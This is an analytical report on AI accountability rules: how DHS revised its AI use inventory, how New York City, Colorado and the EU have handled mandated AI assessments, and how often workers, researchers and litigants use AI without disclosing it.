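The Department of Homeland Security posted its updated AI inventory in July, three months after the April deadline. A partial government shutdown was limiting its operations when the update was due, though agencies had known the date for a year. The department had more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages, and by July it had filled in most of the missing safeguard information. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* compared the new version with January's. The department did not answer FedScoop's questions for the article.

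Two of the changes are only reclassifications. Customs and Border Protection moved its Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity tool from high-impact to "presumed high-impact but determined not", gave no reason and erased the safeguard information it had entered. The department also downgraded its use of the Consular Consolidated Database, which immigration officers search when they screen visa applications and which uses facial recognition to detect fraud. It said this was because the output is not a principal basis for any decision and the tool works as an advanced search function.

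Either downgrade could be right. A search tool that only retrieves documents may deserve a lower category, whereas a face match that leads an officer to suspect fraud is closer to evidence. The inventory lacks the information needed to decide, such as how often officers reject a match. The explanation for the border tool is also missing, although M-25-21 requires agencies to publish a justification for each such decision. Erasing the old entries removed information that would have helped an outsider judge the new label.

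By contrast, the department raised the Transportation Security Administration's Answer Engine, a screening tool, to high-impact. It described the tool's safeguards but marked the appeals process "not applicable", which is closest to partial compliance. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, welcomed the upgrade but objected to the answer on appeals, because an error could take away someone's freedom to travel.

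Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved its licence-plate capture tool back to the pilot stage, again without explanation, and deleted its safeguard fields, which were all marked "in progress". If ICE really cut the tool back to a small trial, this was partial abstention. If officers kept using it as before, only the label changed, with the same effect as a downgrade. The pilot exemption covers a *proposed* use of limited scale and duration, which fits poorly with a tool that had been in operation for ten months, since September 2025.

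The clearest case of **concealment**, which need not be deliberate, is ICE's real-time translation service. The January inventory listed it as not yet deployed, but the July version gave a start date of June 2025, so officers had been using it in immigration interviews for about a year before the public record showed it. M-25-21 presumes translation to be high-impact when it directly informs an agency's decision, and a mistranslated answer in such an interview could do real damage. Bowman allowed that ICE might not have hidden the tool on purpose, and a clerical error would explain the January entry just as well. He called the July entry, which names the supplier and describes the risks and precautions, a good disclosure.

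Agencies can also lawfully use AI for months before disclosing it, because they have to publish their inventories only once a year. In May 2025, ICE and Customs and Border Protection began using Mobile Fortify, an app that matches photographs of faces against a database. FedScoop found it in the department's inventory the following January.

The department retired four tools, and these are the hardest changes to attribute to the requirement. One was a coding aid at Customs and Border Protection that was never high-impact, so the safeguards cannot explain its removal. The other three were high-impact:

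- The Coast Guard had used FLIR 280 HD since September 2024 to spot people in distress in the water, although the earlier inventory called it a pilot.
- ICE had used the "Hurricane Score" since 2019 to rate, from one to five, how likely a person awaiting an immigration decision was to disappear.
- ICE had used an AI tool to screen job applicants' résumés since January 2026.

Each of the three cases counts as **abstention** only if the requirement caused the decision, and other causes are possible. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the Hurricane Score had not helped ICE as intended. Use of the résumé tool ended while ICE faced criticism over its rapid hiring. Contracts also expire, and about 9% of all entries in the 2025 inventory were for retired uses.

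The inventory also lists systems as "retired" without recording what, if anything, replaced them. The Coast Guard may have switched to a better detector, which would make people in the water safer, or it may now rely on a tired crew member with binoculars, which could make them less safe even though the agency has one fewer unassessed AI system. Similarly, an officer may now judge the risk of flight without a score, or use a score from another system.

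The department deleted one further entry, AskTSA, without marking it as retired. The tool had helped staff sort and summarise travellers' questions since December 2024. The department may have stopped using the tool, merged its entry with another or kept using it without listing it. The tool sounds low-risk, so the omission may matter little, but someone who read only the July inventory would not know that the tool had existed.

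### What "principal basis" changed

Many of the downgrades rest on the phrase "principal basis". M-24-10 already defined rights-impacting AI, and most safety-impacting AI, by whether its output served as "a principal basis" for a decision. It used a broader phrase, "control or significantly influence", for a list of purposes it presumed to be covered, such as identifying criminal suspects. The memoranda therefore differ less than Brookings suggests when it describes the Trump administration as replacing the broader test with one of whether AI was "the principal basis" for an outcome.

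Under OMB's 2024 rules, a tool that significantly influenced one of those activities was covered until the chief AI officer personally decided otherwise, after a written risk assessment of that system. The list in M-25-21 applies only to AI that already serves as a principal basis, and "an appropriate agency official" can remove a tool from it by notifying the chief AI officer in writing. Borderline tools therefore tend to lose the default coverage they had under the 2024 rules, although the final definition has barely changed. A decision can have several principal bases, so an official who reads "a principal basis" as "the principal basis" will exempt tools that the text covers.

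The share of uses that agencies marked fell from 16.5% in 2024 to 12.3% in 2025, partly because NASA newly listed about 400 research projects. Without NASA, the 2025 share is about 14%. Brookings could follow 207 marked uses and found that 32 were downgraded, with agencies citing the principal-basis test for at least 17 of them. The change's direct effect on existing tools therefore looks modest. The effect on new tools may be larger, since they have no earlier label to remove. The 2025 inventory has 110 uses in the category "presumed high-impact but determined not", and Wirtschafter told FedScoop that many agencies gave the same reason for them.

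There is a reasonable case for a narrow test. If any influence on a decision triggered a full assessment, agencies would have to assess ordinary search software and would have less time for the tools that matter. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, argued that "overly cautious" agencies had wrongly assumed that all AI in hiring was high-impact. In guidance described in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), the office concluded that tools for evaluating applicants usually are not. ICE had retired its résumé screener a few weeks earlier. If the office is right, some agencies had been avoiding AI in hiring because of a requirement that did not apply to them.

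Under the guidance, an AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the underlying data and reasoning before adopting the result. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the guidance helpful overall but objected that a tool which assesses, summarises and recommends candidates will affect who gets the job. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, makes a similar objection to Homeland Security's reliance on human review. Friedler would instead ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all, which she considers a much easier distinction to make.

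Friedler's test is easier to apply, but it would cover a lot of harmless software. The narrower test is defensible only if officials properly check the software's output, and staffing gives some reason to doubt that they do. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that an IT official at the Department of Agriculture used that word in October 2026 to describe keeping a human in the loop after cuts. An official with two minutes per file cannot independently check the data and the reasoning, and an agency that downgrades a use on the assumption that they can is mistaken even by the personnel office's own standard. Under M-25-21, a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". The inventories would be far more informative about the quality of reviews if agencies published how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they overrule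 the software.

### Waivers and omissions since July

Homeland Security has since given itself another way to avoid AI requirements. A directive that took effect in September 2026 lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement in the department's own AI policy, including its bans on certain uses, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026). Bowman pointed out that such a waiver needs no independent review or public notice and has no expiry date. It must still be consistent with government-wide policy, so on paper the stricter conditions in M-25-21 continue to apply to high-impact AI. An ICE spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency would check any AI used under a $125 million surveillance contract against the new directive, though this is less reassuring if one official can waive the directive.

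Official and outside reviewers have reached different verdicts on the department's transparency. Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found in February 2026 that the January inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). This was some progress, since GAO had earlier found incomplete or inaccurate data in the inventories of 15 out of 20 agencies. In October, however, *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argued that the department and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's minimal standards. The translation service's January entry helps explain the disagreement, because it included the required deployment status but the status was wrong.

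Uses that an agency never lists are even harder to assess. The FBI's top AI official disclosed in 2026 that the bureau had 139 approved uses, more than double the number in its public inventory, according to FedScoop's *AI use case inventory*. Some of the unlisted uses may be new or not yet running. Agencies may also lawfully leave out national security uses, and the FBI probably has many. The gap therefore does not show how much the FBI is concealing, but more than half of its approved uses are missing from the public record on which all these comparisons depend.

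## How have private firms responded to AI laws in New York, Colorado and the European Union?

New York City, Colorado and the European Union have all passed laws that make private firms assess certain uses of AI, but only New York City's assessment duty has taken effect. Of the three, it therefore has the only record of what firms do under such a duty. In Colorado and the EU, the most visible response so far has been pressure to change the law.

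### New York leaves the decision to employers

New York's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*, an employer may not use such a tool in the city without a bias audit and notices to candidates. The department began enforcing the law in July 2023. The yearly audit measures how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, or how highly it scores them. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool.

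The law applies only if the software "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. The city's rules define this as relying on the software's score alone, giving the score more weight than any other factor, or letting it overrule other conclusions. An employer that treats the score as one of several equally important factors is not covered. The law provides no formal way to challenge an employer's judgement about whether it is covered.

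For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators looked for audits and notices in the autumn of 2023. They searched as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes per employer on its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice, including 11 that had posted both. The proportions were similar among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York, of which 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice.

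Null compliance makes the rate of about 5% hard to interpret, because nobody knows how many of the 391 employers had to publish anything. The researchers also drew the sample from a list to which they had deliberately added employers they knew had published audits, which probably raised the rate. But the students did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants, which may have lowered it.

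The employers' own explanations are more informative, though few gave any. Of the 26 that answered a follow-up email, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Some may have been right, and others may have interpreted the definition in their own favour. One company said it had stopped using hiring tools for New York jobs because of the law but still used them elsewhere. Whether this helped applicants depends on how fairly the company's recruiters choose without the software. Another employer published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool wasn't covered, so a published audit doesn't prove that the law applied.

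Some employers may also be concealing audit results. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. The published results are consistent with this. Auditors calculate an "impact ratio" by dividing one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group, and a ratio below 0.8 can attract attention under federal discrimination law. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Auditors have a commercial interest in saying so, but they also see the results that clients keep private. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the study began. It did not reply to the researchers, and it may have stopped using the tool.

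More audits have appeared since. A team including Metaxa (2025) collected 116 that were public at some point between July 2023 and early November 2024. That total doesn't show whether compliance improved, because there is no count of the tools in use.

### What the state auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city department had reviewed the bias audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same material, though these were not proven violations and one company may account for several of them. Checking these audits should have been the easiest part of enforcement because they were public,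 whereas an employer that wrongly decides the law doesn't apply leaves the department nothing to review.

The department relied on complaints to find such employers, but when state auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. *Null Compliance*, published in 2024, reported no known complaints. Better call handling would have only a limited effect, because rejected applicants rarely know that software scored their applications, let alone how much weight the scores carried.

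At the top rate of $1,500 a day, a single continuing violation could cost an employer $547,500 in a year. By comparison, the company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a federal case over software that rejected older applicants. In terms of the choice model, the city's problem is that violations are unlikely to be detected, and a larger fine would do little to change that.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff and write down its procedures. It also promised to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools "where appropriate", the only one of these measures that could show whether an employer had misjudged whether the law applied to it. DLA Piper warned clients in January 2026 to expect more investigations and higher penalties, but by then the department had only made commitments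 and had no new enforcement record. The firm also suggested that employers consider having outside lawyers review their audits under legal privilege, which can keep the findings confidential. Confidentiality might encourage a nervous employer to look for problems, but applicants would not learn the results.

### Colorado repeals its act before it applies

Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered many more decisions than New York's law, including those about loans, housing, education and health care as well as jobs. It would have required developers and users of AI to take care to avoid discrimination. Organisations using AI for these decisions would also have had to run a risk management programme and carry out impact assessments. On 14 May 2026, about six weeks before these duties were to start, Governor Jared Polis signed a law replacing the Act.

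The new law drops all of those duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) describes the remaining duties. An organisation must give notice if it uses software that "materially influences" a decision, and must explain the software's role within 30 days if the decision goes against someone. That person can ask to correct wrong data and have a human reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". Developers must tell customers about their software's known risks and limitations, but neither developers nor customers have to look for unknown ones.

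Several pressures contributed to the repeal. Polis was already complaining of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed the original act, and he soon set up a group to revise it. Technology companies lobbied hard, and Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026) describes warnings that such companies would avoid doing business in the state. Attempts to amend the act failed in 2025, in both the regular session and a special session.

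Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued over Colorado's AI act on 9 April 2026, arguing that it violated free speech and equal protection under the US Constitution. Efforts to revise the act had already been under way for two years, so the lawsuit can't have caused them, though it may have hurried the legislature. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) suggests that the legislative process also influenced the lawsuit, which reflected growing concern that lawmakers would not change the act in time.

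Colorado also faced federal pressure. The Trump administration wanted to override state AI laws, and on 24 April the Justice Department (2026) announced that it was seeking to join xAI's case. It objected that the act made companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between races and sexes, while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. These objections apply most directly to the duty to avoid discrimination, so they explain less well why Colorado also dropped its requirements for risk management programmes and impact assessments, which businesses had attacked mainly as burdensome. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also lists Europe's May 2026 agreement to delay its own rules as an influence. That agreement may have reassured legislators, but it came too late to explain a bill introduced on 1 May.

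The replacement law had support beyond industry. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records votes of 34–1 in the Senate and 57–6 in the House. The Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists the state's technology association, the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado and a disability rights coalition as supporters at the committee hearing, while the Colorado Chamber of Commerce and Consumer Reports wanted amendments. The hospital association was also in favour, and hospitals had little to lose, because the new law largely exempts health providers covered by federal privacy rules. A Colorado hospital with the triage tool described earlier would owe its patients little more than a general notice that it uses advanced technology.

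Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez sponsored both the original act and its replacement. He told CBS News (2026) that the first version "was pretty aggressive."

### The argument over coverage continues

Colorado's new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and firms are still trying to narrow it. The main dispute is over what "materially influences" means. Under draft rules from October 2026, the state would presume that software influenced a decision if its output concerned the person being decided on, the decision-maker reviewed that output and the outcome was consistent with it. An organisation could rebut the presumption, for example by showing that someone had independently reviewed substantial other information. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* concluded from an earlier draft that the presumption would cover a recruiter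 who looks at a ranked list and hires from the top.

Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because a careful reviewer and an accurate tool will often agree even if the reviewer ignores the tool. That is true, but the employer is much better placed than the applicant to show how it made the decision. The presumption would therefore fix part of the problem in New York, where an employer can decide that its software carries little weight without ever having to show why.

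Crenshaw also asked for at least another 12 months to comply, or a binding grace period. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and for now it may be unable to pursue even those. In response to xAI's suit against the 2024 act, the attorney general agreed to a court order that suspends enforcement of that act and of any replacement passed in the same session. The order therefore shields every firm from enforcement of the new law until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block the act. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was still suspended in October.

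### Europe postpones its high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act applies its heaviest assessment duties to "high-risk" systems. These are either stand-alone systems used in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing, or safety components of products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices and toys. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works, and make it accurate, secure and open to human oversight. The provider must then show that the system meets these requirements. For most stand-alone systems, the provider assesses this itself.

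An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028, a one-year delay, for AI in products. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that most transparency duties kept their original dates, as did the separate duties on the largest general-purpose models.

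The official reason for the delay is that the technical standards were still not ready and some countries had not set up their authorities. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* also gives the missing standards as the main reason, while noting that both industry and member states had raised concerns. In Colorado, by contrast, the complaint was mostly about the duties themselves. The Omnibus also softens a duty to train staff about AI and extends concessions for small firms to somewhat larger ones. Neither change depends on a technical standard, so reducing the burden on business was evidently a separate aim.

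Lawmakers did reject one concession, the European Commission's proposal to stop requiring providers to register certain systems in a public EU database. These are systems on the high-risk list that the provider has decided pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task. The final law keeps the registration requirement in a simpler form, and authorities can ask for the provider's reasoning. Outsiders will be able to see this kind of reclassification, which they cannot do in New York, but they still won't see systems that providers conclude were never on the list.

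The delay also allows more systems to qualify for an exemption for older systems. A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the duties begin can generally keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but others have no fixed deadline. Providers therefore have 16 more months to bring stand-alone systems to market under the exemption, and afterwards a reason to avoid significant design changes, which could discourage safety improvements. For example, a company that finds its hiring software unfair to older applicants might hesitate to rebuild it if only the new version would need a full assessment.

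### Were the changes justified?

Delay is easiest to justify for firms, especially small ones, that could not tell what the law required and might have had to pay for an assessment twice. Enforcing the original European deadline might have produced a lot of hurried paperwork or led some small providers to withdraw useful products. The EU also kept the substance of its duties for high-risk AI systems, so firms that had started preparing have not wasted their work.

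Protecting small firms is a weaker justification for what Colorado did. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that the new law applies to organisations of any size, whereas California's comparable rules exempt many smaller businesses. Colorado lightened the duties for everyone, including large companies that could easily have afforded an impact assessment. It could instead have exempted small firms, or kept assessments for the riskiest uses.

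The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigns for privacy and civil rights, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the state removed important safety and testing requirements and exempted many of the industries most likely to use AI for these decisions. The remaining rights to an explanation and a human review have value, and may help a rejected applicant more than an employer's impact assessment that nobody reads. But applicants must suspect a problem before they can use those rights, and a pattern of bias is hard to see from a single rejection, whereas an assessment can compare thousands of decisions.

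New York's audit law fell short largely because it let employers decide whether they were covered and the city department rarely checked. Supporters of Colorado's repeal can cite it as a warning that required audits may achieve little, but it is poor evidence of what audits can find when someone does check. Colorado could have gathered better evidence by running its original rules for a year or two, at some cost to businesses. It instead dropped the assessments without learning how much they would cost or how many biased systems they would catch.

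The EU can still run that test if it keeps to the new dates. Under the Omnibus, the Commission should have the standards and guidance ready in time, but the duties will start on those dates even if it does not. If the standards are late again, providers will have the same argument for another delay in 2027.

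## How much AI use goes on undisclosed, and do rules cause it?

The laws in New York, Colorado and the EU put duties on organisations, but individual employees often decide for themselves to use AI, and their employers may never find out. To judge how common undisclosed use is, it helps to distinguish between using an unapproved tool, breaking the employer's stated policy, and hiding AI use from a manager.

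Staff can use an unapproved tool, break AI policy or hide their AI use without doing the other two. A nurse who types a patient's symptoms into a personal chatbot account is using an unapproved tool, but she isn't breaking AI policy if the hospital has none, or hiding her use if she tells the ward manager. A colleague might use the hospital's own tool but break policy by skipping a required check. A doctor might draft letters with an approved assistant, as the policy allows, but let everyone think he wrote them himself.

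### What workers admit to

One of the largest surveys, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), comes from the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including more than 32,000 workers, between November 2024 and January 2025. Workers who used AI rated how often they had done various things, from "never" to "very often". Of these workers, 57% had been less than open about their AI use, for example by presenting AI-generated content as their own or avoiding revealing that they had used AI. 56% had used AI without knowing whether their employer allowed it, and 48% had uploaded company information, such as sales or customer data, to a public AI tool.

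These figures count everyone who did not answer "never". Someone who once tidied up an email with ChatGPT and didn't mention it could be among the 57%. Counting only people who answered at least "sometimes" gives lower figures, such as 34% for uploading company information. But as Gillespie and colleagues point out, people tend to under-report behaviour that makes them look bad, even in an anonymous survey.

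The research and advisory company Gartner (2026) surveyed 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries in early 2026. Of those whose employers gave them AI tools, 88% also used personal AI tools for work, often to save time. This figure does not measure how many people hide their AI use, because some employers may permit personal tools and some managers may know that their staff use them. The Melbourne study's 57% does not measure shadow AI either, because people can also keep quiet about using approved tools.

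Both surveys have backers with an interest in the subject. KPMG, which helped fund the Melbourne study, advises companies on AI, though the university ran the research independently and published its questions. Gartner announced its results alongside an offer of further advice to clients. Surveys paid for by cybersecurity vendors deserve even less weight, because many of these vendors sell software that detects or blocks unapproved AI, and alarming figures help them sell it. A vendor can produce such figures without making anything up, by counting any unapproved use, however trivial, recruiting respondents who use a lot of technology, or publicising only the worst answer.

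### Comparing signs of AI use with disclosures

People who hide their AI use at work may also hide it from a survey. A better test is to compare signs of AI in finished work with what people disclosed. Scientific papers provide the most data for this.

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, studied 5.2 million papers published in 5,114 journals between 2021 and mid-2025. About 70% of the journals had an AI policy, which nearly always allowed AI but required authors to disclose it. Of the 75,172 papers published since 2023 that the researchers had in full text, only 76 (about 0.1%) disclosed using AI for writing. The disclosure rate had risen to 0.43% by early 2025. By then, about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI use in their text for every one that disclosed it.

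The real gap may be smaller. He and Bu looked for disclosures in the methods and acknowledgements sections, but some journals ask for them elsewhere, such as just before the references or in a cover letter. Their method also can't distinguish a paragraph that AI wrote from one it polished, and an author might reasonably think polishing needs no disclosure.

Publishers that can see what authors declare at submission find more disclosure. The medical publisher BMJ Group began requiring disclosure of AI use in April 2024. AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues found that 5.7% of the next 25,114 submissions disclosed it (*Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*). They contrast this with surveys in which 50% to 76% of researchers said they used AI. But those surveys covered AI use in general, and a researcher who uses AI for some papers may not use it for all.

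The American Association for Cancer Research ran an AI detector on submissions to its journals and found AI-generated text in 23% of the abstracts submitted in 2024, according to Evanko and Di Natale's *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*. The detector seems reliable on this kind of writing, since it flagged only 40 of 18,467 abstracts from before ChatGPT existed. The publisher required authors to disclose AI use, but fewer than a quarter did, according to infoDOCKET's *AI tool detects LLM generated text in research papers and peer reviews* (2025). The share of AI-using authors who disclose it could therefore be anywhere from about one in 40 to nearly one in four, depending on the journals and on where researchers look, but even the higher figure is a minority.

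Canada's Federal Court has had even fewer disclosures. Since late 2023 it has required lawyers and litigants to declare any AI-generated content in their filings. Of almost 28,000 filings in 2024, "only three or four" included a declaration, according to CBA National's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know*. Chief Justice Paul Crampton suggested that people might not be using AI, might not know about the rule, or might be deliberately ignoring it.

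The first is hard to believe. If AI had generated content in just 1% of the filings, the court should have received about 280 declarations. Crampton also told Schmitz (2025), in *CJ Crampton says Federal Court ‘won’t hesitate’ to impose costs on lawyers*, that more than half the room raise their hands when speakers at legal conferences ask who uses AI. Law360 Canada's *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar’s & litigants’ non-disclosure* explains that the rule does not cover tools such as grammar checkers, so some of those lawyers may have had nothing to declare.

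Studies of American courts also suggest that AI-written filings are common, at least among people without lawyers. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, examined complaints by self-represented plaintiffs in two categories of federal case and estimated that 13.9% of those not written on standard forms showed signs of AI drafting. *Pro Se Automation* used a commercial detector on a sample of 1,600 federal complaints and found that the flagged share rose from almost nothing before ChatGPT to more than 18% in 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that this study depends on a detector whose workings outsiders cannot inspect. The objection is fair, but Cohen-Sasson set a threshold using complaints from before generative AI and also found a substantial share.

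The Canadian court has few ways to find undeclared AI use unless something goes wrong. It caught one immigration lawyer in 2025 because his filing cited two cases that did not exist. The court ordered him to pay $100, its first such penalty. In the choice model, both the chance of detection and the fine are close to zero.

### Network records and a hospital audit

Employers can also check their own networks. In the Australian state of Victoria, a child protection worker used ChatGPT to draft a report for a court deciding whether to remove a young child from home. The report played down the danger to the child, although this did not change the court's decision. The state's privacy regulator investigated and reported that nearly 900 of the department's employees, almost 13%, had visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023 (OVIC, 2024). The department reviewed a year of cases from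 the worker's wider unit and found 100 with signs that staff may have used ChatGPT to draft documents.

The 13% could overstate or understate use for work. Some staff may have visited ChatGPT only out of curiosity, and others may have used it on their own phones, which the department's records would miss. The department also could not tell whether staff had entered personal information about families.

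Hospitals have similar gaps. *Carbon Reporting Practices in the NHS* notes that nobody knows how much staff in Britain's health service use chatbots it did not buy. A Romanian hospital has better records, because it logs uploads and visits to outside AI sites from its workstations. Tănase, Mureșan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use*, used those logs and patients' notes to audit 87 nurses who respond when an approved AI system warns that a patient is getting worse. The hospital's procedure required nurses to verify the AI's output, record which tool and version they used, tell patients in some cases, and report implausible alerts. It also banned them from sending identifiable patient data to an unapproved AI tool.

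Only 44 of the 87 nurses met all five requirements in each of ten randomly chosen cases. A nurse who once forgot to note the software version would fail, as would one who pasted a patient's record into a chatbot. The other 43 nurses broke the hospital's policy at least once, but mostly or entirely while using an approved tool, so the result does not measure how common shadow AI was. The logs caught some transfers of patient data to unapproved tools, but they could not cover nurses' own devices.

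Among nurses who had taken a course on AI rules, 70% met every requirement, compared with 36% of the others. The difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers weighted the groups to make them more alike. Training may still help, since a study of 87 nurses could easily miss a real effect.

### Why people keep quiet

Some people do not realise they have anything to disclose. In the Melbourne survey, 19% of employees did not know whether their employer had a policy on generative AI. Convenience probably explains much of why people use outside tools. Gartner found that people who combined personal and company AI tools were 1.7 times as likely to report saving significant time as those who used only company tools.

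People who know the rules may still stay silent about using AI because of how others would react. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which more than 5,000 participants judged supervisors, professors, analysts, investment funds and others. Participants consistently had less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who did not. Schilke and Reimann attribute this mainly to a feeling that using AI was not a legitimate way to do the work. The loss of trust was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* describes earlier experiments by another team, in which people were less inclined to believe news if they knew AI had written it.

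People who used AI secretly lost more trust when someone else exposed them than people who disclosed it themselves, so honesty is the better choice if exposure is likely enough. Suppose an employee loses 10 points of a manager's trust by disclosing AI use and 20 by being exposed. Staying silent then loses less trust on average if the chance of exposure is below one half, and for an ordinary email or report it is usually far below that. In the experiments, people still lost trust when disclosure was compulsory, so a rule that only requires honesty leaves the incentive to stay silent in place. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, Schilke and Reimann say it is unclear whether the effect will fade as AI becomes more common.

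The experiments measured how observers judge AI users, not what the users fear. Users may plausibly fear looking lazy, which is similar but not identical to the doubts about legitimacy that Schilke and Reimann found. Fear of losing one's job is better documented, but its connection with hiding AI use is not. Gartner found widespread anxiety about AI taking jobs but linked it to slower adoption. An anxious employee might avoid AI, or might use it and conceal how much of the job it can do. But 48% of employees in the Melbourne survey worried about being left behind if they did not use AI. Someone who has that worry and also expects colleagues to disapprove has a good reason to use AI without disclosing it.

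### Do stricter rules lead to more hidden use?

The Melbourne survey allows a comparison between employers because it asked employees about their employer's policy and about behaviour such as uploading company information or copyrighted material to public AI tools.

| Employer's policy on generative AI, according to the employee | Share of employees | Share of AI users reporting such behaviour |
|---|---|---|
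| Bans it | 6% | 67% |
| Guides its use | 41% | 56% |
| No policy | 34% | 33% |
| Don't know | 19% | 38% |

This is only a correlation, so it doesn't show that bans backfire. An employer may have banned AI because staff were already pasting confidential files into chatbots. Heavy users may also be more likely to know what the policy is. One of the questions behind these percentages asked whether people had used AI in ways that contravened policies or guidelines, and an employee whose workplace has no policy can hardly say yes.

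Such comparisons can be misleading. In the same survey, workers with AI training reported more careless or inappropriate use than those without it (63% against 46%), and a difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often people used AI, but the training seems unlikely to have caused the carelessness. The survey also found a correlation that favours rules, as employees who reported more governance of AI at work, such as monitoring and clear accountability, used AI slightly less often and thought more critically about its output.

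A new rule also changes what counts as a violation. Suppose that 13 of every 100 staff use ChatGPT before their employer bans it and 5 do afterwards. The number of rule-breakers has risen from zero to 5, even though use has fallen by more than half. Counting only violations would make the ban look harmful. The remaining 5 may well hide their use more carefully, so a fair test has to measure both how much people use AI and how open they are about it.

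Scientific journals allow a somewhat better comparison. He and Bu found that AI-generated text grew at about the same rate in journals with and without AI policies, which suggests that the policies did not affect AI use. About 70% of journals had a policy, and two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use appeared in those journals. Assuming that papers were spread evenly across journals, this is roughly the share we would expect if the policies did not affect disclosure either. But He and Bu did not know when each journal had adopted its policy, and some policies may have been too new to have had an effect.

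The cancer journals banned reviewers from using AI in late 2023, which allows a before-and-after comparison. The number of reviewers' comments that the detector flagged fell from 46 to 34 in the last quarter of that year. Evanko and Di Natale's abstract reports a drop of more than 50%, but it is about 26%, and with so few cases it could be due to chance. The number then started rising again, and in 2024 the detector flagged 348 of 7,211 comments (4.8%), all written while the ban was in force. There was no comparison group of similar journals without a ban, so AI use might have grown even faster without one. Nothing in the figures suggests that the ban increased AI use.

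Undisclosed use is also common where there are few rules on AI. In 2023 the Victorian department had general policies on privacy and technology, but none on when staff could use tools like ChatGPT. Only afterwards did OVIC order it to ban and block them for child protection staff. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran 186,507 articles from the summer of 2025 through an AI detector, which flagged about 9% as partly or wholly AI-generated. They then checked 200 flagged articles by hand and found that only seven disclosed any use of AI. They also looked for AI policies at 200 outlets and found that 186 had no public one, though some may have had internal ones. The detector's maker, Pangram Labs, took part in the study and has an interest in showing that undisclosed AI is widespread. The hand check relied on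 its detector to select the articles, but not to determine whether they disclosed AI use.

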